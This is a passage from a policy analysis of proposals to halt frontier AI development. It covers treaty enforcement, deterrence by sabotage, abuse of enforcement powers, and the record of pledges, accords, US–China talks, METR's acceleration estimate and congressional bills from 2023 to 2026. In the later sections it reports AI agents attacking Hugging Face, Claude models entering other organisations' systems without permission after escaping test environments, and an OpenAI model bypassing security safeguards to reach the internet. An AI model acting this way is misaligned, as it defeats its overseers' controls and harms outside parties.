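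A member could also leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke wouldn't include a right to leave.

If the United States and China deadlocked, the halt would continue under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues but could end under Finke's plan. A government that fears being trapped would therefore prefer Finke's plan, while one that suspects its rival is just waiting for the fifth year would prefer the treaty. Four months' notice also seems short if members keep their chips, because a country could start a huge training run the day its notice expired.

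### Sanctions, chips and force

A country may also break an agreement openly. The draft treaty's sanctions and chip embargo could work well against a small country that can't make its own AI chips, but they would be much less effective against the United States or China, which already have huge numbers of chips and could retaliate.

Scher and colleagues admit that a country with its chips intact might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, starting again could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Some other proposals give members keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could stop development by withholding its key. That might deter cheating better than sanctions, but it requires secure hardware that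 doesn't exist yet.

The draft treaty's last resort is bombing data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea widely known in 2023, when he called in *Time* for a moratorium on frontier AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his view that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

### Deterrence without a treaty

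Countries could also threaten one another's AI projects without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, covertly at first, then through open cyberattacks, and by bombing data centres only as a last resort.

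Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the clearest reason for a state to attack a rival's AI project would be a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They argue that states will be tempted to attack such a project anyway, so it is safer to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. They also want inspections, and want states to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals see it as hostile.

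There are precedents for sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's. North Korea has nuclear weapons today, so sabotage doesn't always work.

The threat may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project gets sabotaged. Suppose success is worth *V*, rivals stop the project with probability *q*, and being stopped costs *C* on top of losing the project. Trying is better than giving up when

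(1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*

If *C* is zero, trying is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *C* has to be more than a ninth of *V* to deter anyone, which is a lot if the prize is world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country that went ahead, because protecting the project would use up resources and the threats would push the country towards less dangerous methods.

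States also need to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most forecasts, it would take months or years. They report that Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that states could reliably tell who had attacked them. They reply that a state can fear sabotage of its project without knowing who might carry it out.

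The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. A state with poor information might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if countries learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Analysts disagree about whether to encourage such protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI infrastructure more resilient so that countries have less to fear from attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war.

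States would need much the same information for MAIM as for a treaty, but they would have to get it mostly by spying, so MAIM is a poor replacement for inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threats would eventually persuade states to accept inspections. That is possible, but the threats could also make governments more secretive.

### Who controls the enforcers

A body with the power to stop AI development might attract people who want power. Emerj's *Regulation of AI as a Means to Power* argues that people and countries that can't win by building AI will try to win by regulating it, while claiming to act for everyone. Its main example is OpenAI, which began by promising to spread AI's benefits widely and later set up a for-profit company so that it could compete. The essay also says that some leaders of AI ethics groups privately admit to wanting power, but it doesn't name them,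 and a few private conversations can't show how common the motive is. It regards AI companies as equally selfish and calls for a balance of power, so it argues more for restraining regulators than for having none.

The harm a corrupt official could do would depend on the body's powers. An inspector could leak secrets, harass researchers or ignore one country's cheating, but would have no frontier model to use in a coup. Someone who controlled everyone's chips could blackmail countries by threatening to turn the chips off. The greatest danger would come from a body that ran the world's only frontier AI project, because its leaders would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Finke thinks such a project could become powerful compared with a single member state. Scher and colleagues suggest creating one, under global monitoring, as a possible condition for lifting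 the halt, so the risk of a power grab could be greatest when the halt ends.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This reply is strong if somebody would otherwise soon build a superintelligence that obeys its makers. People who doubt this will think the treaty accepts definite surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

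Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use checks on compliance for political repression. Proposed safeguards include shared control, narrow legal powers and openness. Scher suggests that software review researchers' code first, so that people see only what it flags, and that an international judge approve searches. Baker and colleagues would monitor only sites with thousands of chips, use methods that keep code and models confidential, and require several parties to approve any punishment.

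A strict halt would make some of these safeguards hard to keep. The draft treaty's limits apply to clusters far smaller than those Baker and colleagues would monitor, and its research ban would require governments to watch thousands of scientists. Higher limits and a shorter halt would require less surveillance but leave more room for dangerous progress.

The United States and China would each have a veto in the draft treaty's council, so neither could easily turn the council against the other. But the vetoes would do little to protect a third country that both want to bully, or a scientist whose own government is abusing its powers. A veto could also let either country block action over its own cheating, leaving the other with only the threats it could make alone.

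## What governments and companies have done to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

No government has agreed to halt AI development, so none has had to verify a halt. But people have been trying to slow AI since 2023, and the results are the most direct evidence on whether anyone can.

Statements signed by famous people often get as much attention as laws, which makes the record easy to misread. Signing a call for restraint has few consequences for the signers. Making a promise has more consequences for a company, at least if other people notice when the company breaks it, and governments can punish those who disobey a law. But AI slows down only if developers train or use new models later than they otherwise would have. Measurements of that delay are the best evidence of a slowdown, but they are also the rarest.

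### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to check the pause, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

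No company paused. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he criticised the letter, so the letter probably wasn't his reason. Several companies were training the models that would overtake GPT-4, but no rival's model clearly beat it until early 2024, so someone looking only at released models might have thought the pause had happened.

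Governments responded with milder measures than a moratorium. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. The order didn't slow anyone directly, but officials would need such information to enforce a pause.

The order lasted 15 months, until Trump repealed many of Biden's rules on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). In June 2026 Trump issued his own order on frontier models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The next president can repeal such orders in a day, so they are a poor basis for a halt meant to last for years.

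### The 2025 statement and public opinion

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The 2023 letter had asked for a fixed pause in all the largest training runs, whereas this ban had no end date but would have let companies keep improving AI that fell short of superintelligence.

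More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon and Rice support few of the same causes, so a ban might find supporters in both American parties. The clearest response in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came eleven months later.

Polls also suggest that most Americans would like AI to go more slowly, although the size of the majority depends on the question:

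| Poll of Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% supported a pause in some AI research and 25% opposed it |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 80% wanted government safety rules even if AI developed more slowly |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% wanted superhuman AI to wait until it was proven safe, or never to be built |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly |

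The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a ban when it ran its poll, so Pew's result is safer to rely on. The pollsters didn't ask what people would give up for a slowdown, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still choose a candidate because of rent or taxes. So although the polls are good evidence that a politician who slowed AI wouldn't be going against public opinion, they are weak evidence that voters would punish one who didn't.

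### Promises to stop

Some companies promised to stop under certain conditions. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, made a similar promise. Each would set limits on the risks it would accept, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks within those limits.

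In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that a company pausing alone only changes who leads. That may be right, but competition was no less of a problem in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitments. The episode is good evidence for step 7 of the inevitability claim, that nobody will stop alone, because Anthropic had a stronger public reputation for caution than most of its competitors.

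A conditional promise also depends on who decides whether the condition has been met. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from using its models to automate AI research as low. The evaluation group METR agreed with that rating in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Both judgements can be correct, since an early warning should come before the danger does. Even so, a company that sets its own threshold and decides when it has crossed it can delay having to act.

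### September 2026

During the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that METR later investigated.

Amodei then called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman and Hassabis supported him. None of the three had signed the 2023 letter. This was the biggest change in the record up to that point, because people who could carry out a slowdown were now among those asking for one. But it was still only a call, and Trump dismissed the warnings. Without government backing, the companies had no law to bind them and some reason to fear an antitrust suit.

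At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former presidents, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These would be uses and behaviours that no country would allow, such as AI that copies itself without permission. Such an agreement would restrict particular dangers, but developers could go on improving AI as fast as before.

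### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI of every kind, so the title doesn't mean that the signers were discussing AI far beyond human ability. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

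1. Staff monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that it doesn't break into other systems.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
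4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The part about breaking into other systems responded to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar cases.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signers accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

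None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A company could follow the accord exactly and still train a much more powerful model every month. No Chinese company signed, so the accord doesn't cover the developers of most of the best open-weight models.

The accord could still make a later slowdown easier. Its third layer would put outside evaluators in every company that signed. Because they would already know the company's systems, they could check whether it was complying with a waiting period if the government ever imposed one. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei welcomed the accord for recommending similar steps to the rest of the industry. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, although a voluntary accord can't exempt them from antitrust law.

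On the day of the signing, according to Basu, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI, and OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent in everyday life. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will presumably expect better models.

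### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, but did not meet for a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported from an interview with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that the United States and China would set up a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the best models. Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. The two aims are compatible, because keeping models away from such groups doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.

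Chinese and US officials discussed AI again in September, just before Xi visited Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

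The U.S. and Chinese governments published almost the same text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and, according to Berkowitz, said that China had agreed to use the term. The Chinese version used "artificial intelligence". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

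It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. Sputnik reported no meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but neither their meeting nor the agreement they reached there shows that officials held the promised round of talks.

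Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's promise about nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" made by AI and then as "major" military operations. Letting thousands of small drones choose their own targets might break the agreement under the first description but not the second. Bessent didn't explain how either country would check on the other.

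None of these agreements limits what either country may build. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, so he didn't see the talks as a step towards slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

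The talks still matter for whether a halt is possible. The two governments reached an agreement on weapons and a channel for incidents while competing hard over chips and trade, which is some evidence that rivalry doesn't rule out every kind of agreement. These steps are a small part of the early work in the staged plan by Scher and colleagues. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

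### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Only the companies themselves are known to have delayed frontier training for safety reasons. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the two main cases. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. He stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

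As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards the legal speed limit he wants.

Both companies slowed down despite acknowledging that they could fall behind competitors. This is evidence against the strongest form of step 7, that no developer will ever hold back alone, but only weak evidence against the more careful form, that no developer will hold back alone for long. The postponement Amodei announced was for about a month from the day of the announcement, though it could last longer, and only the company's own judgement keeps it in place. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it could still improve its existing models by fine-tuning them.

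OpenAI's delay is the easier of the two to explain without a general concern about pace, because a company whose model has just escaped its controls has an ordinary reason to fix them before it trains a stronger one. OpenAI still chose safety over speed, though it took an accident to persuade people after warnings had failed.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR has produced the best measurement so far of the pace of AI progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates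 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR relied mainly on an index that Anthropic had adapted from Epoch AI's general index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

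| Method | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was lower with other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

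The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark. METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports disagreements within METR's team. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

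Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason in a race, but it also suits Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did see non-public data, however, and judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

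It would be a little unfair to conclude that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while his own company sped up. He published his essay on 12 September, so only about seven weeks of the year METR measured came after it, and Anthropic announced its delay and its waiting period a month after METR had finished. METR's estimate therefore can't show whether those measures work, but it does show how much speed they would have to remove.

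If Anthropic made almost two years of normal progress in one year, postponing a training run by a month or two undoes only a small part of the gain. The waiting period is probably also too short to cancel it. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every 60 days and all progress stops while it waits, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 74 days, and the company would still be improving its models about 1.5 times as fast as it did before October 2025. Returning to the old speed would take a wait of about 54 days, close to the 60 days at the lower end of Amodei's proposal for a law. These figures overstate the effect of waiting, because people and older models would keep working during that time.

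METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

For people who want an agreement, the most encouraging thing about the assessment is that a very small team at METR was able to estimate a leading company's speed in eleven weeks, when no law obliged the company to let it in. But the work may get harder. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who also work with METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. A rule that limits how fast capabilities may grow will need tests that can still measure the newest models.

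### The laws that exist

Some binding rules on frontier AI are in force, but they mostly require companies to disclose and manage risks. A California law passed in 2025 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company with billions in revenue. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. It also lets the European Commission order a model withdrawn from the EU market, but a developer outside the EU could still train the model and use it for research.

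US export controls have slowed particular developers more than any of these laws have, but they were designed to keep China behind and don't restrict training by American companies.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

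| Proposal | Main difference | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A particular model that the government found dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Progress faster than the government allowed |

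Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act against dangerous models one at a time. With no binding standards to meet, companies would find it hard to know in advance what would get a model blocked, and officials would have to argue that a model was dangerous while its developer argued that it was safe. The Act could prevent a disaster if the tests found the danger in time, but it wouldn't slow the development of models that passed.

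The MONITOR Act would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until the government agreed, which is roughly how drug regulation works. But a company can use a model in its own research before releasing it. If METR is right that AI is behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, delaying release would not affect the main cause of that acceleration. The delay would protect people better from released models than from those a developer keeps private.

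Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power over the pace of AI development. Its embedded evaluators could see how a company used its unreleased models, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grew. A strict enough limit would amount to a halt, at least for American companies. The liability rule would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies might then slow down for fear of liability, even if officials never set a limit.

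Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it were signed at the beginning of 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028. By then, a company moving at the speed METR estimated for Anthropic could have made as much progress as would previously have taken it nearly three years.

Even that timetable is optimistic, because any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again in the next. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington shifts, so the next Congress may be more open to them. But Trump could veto whatever it passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.
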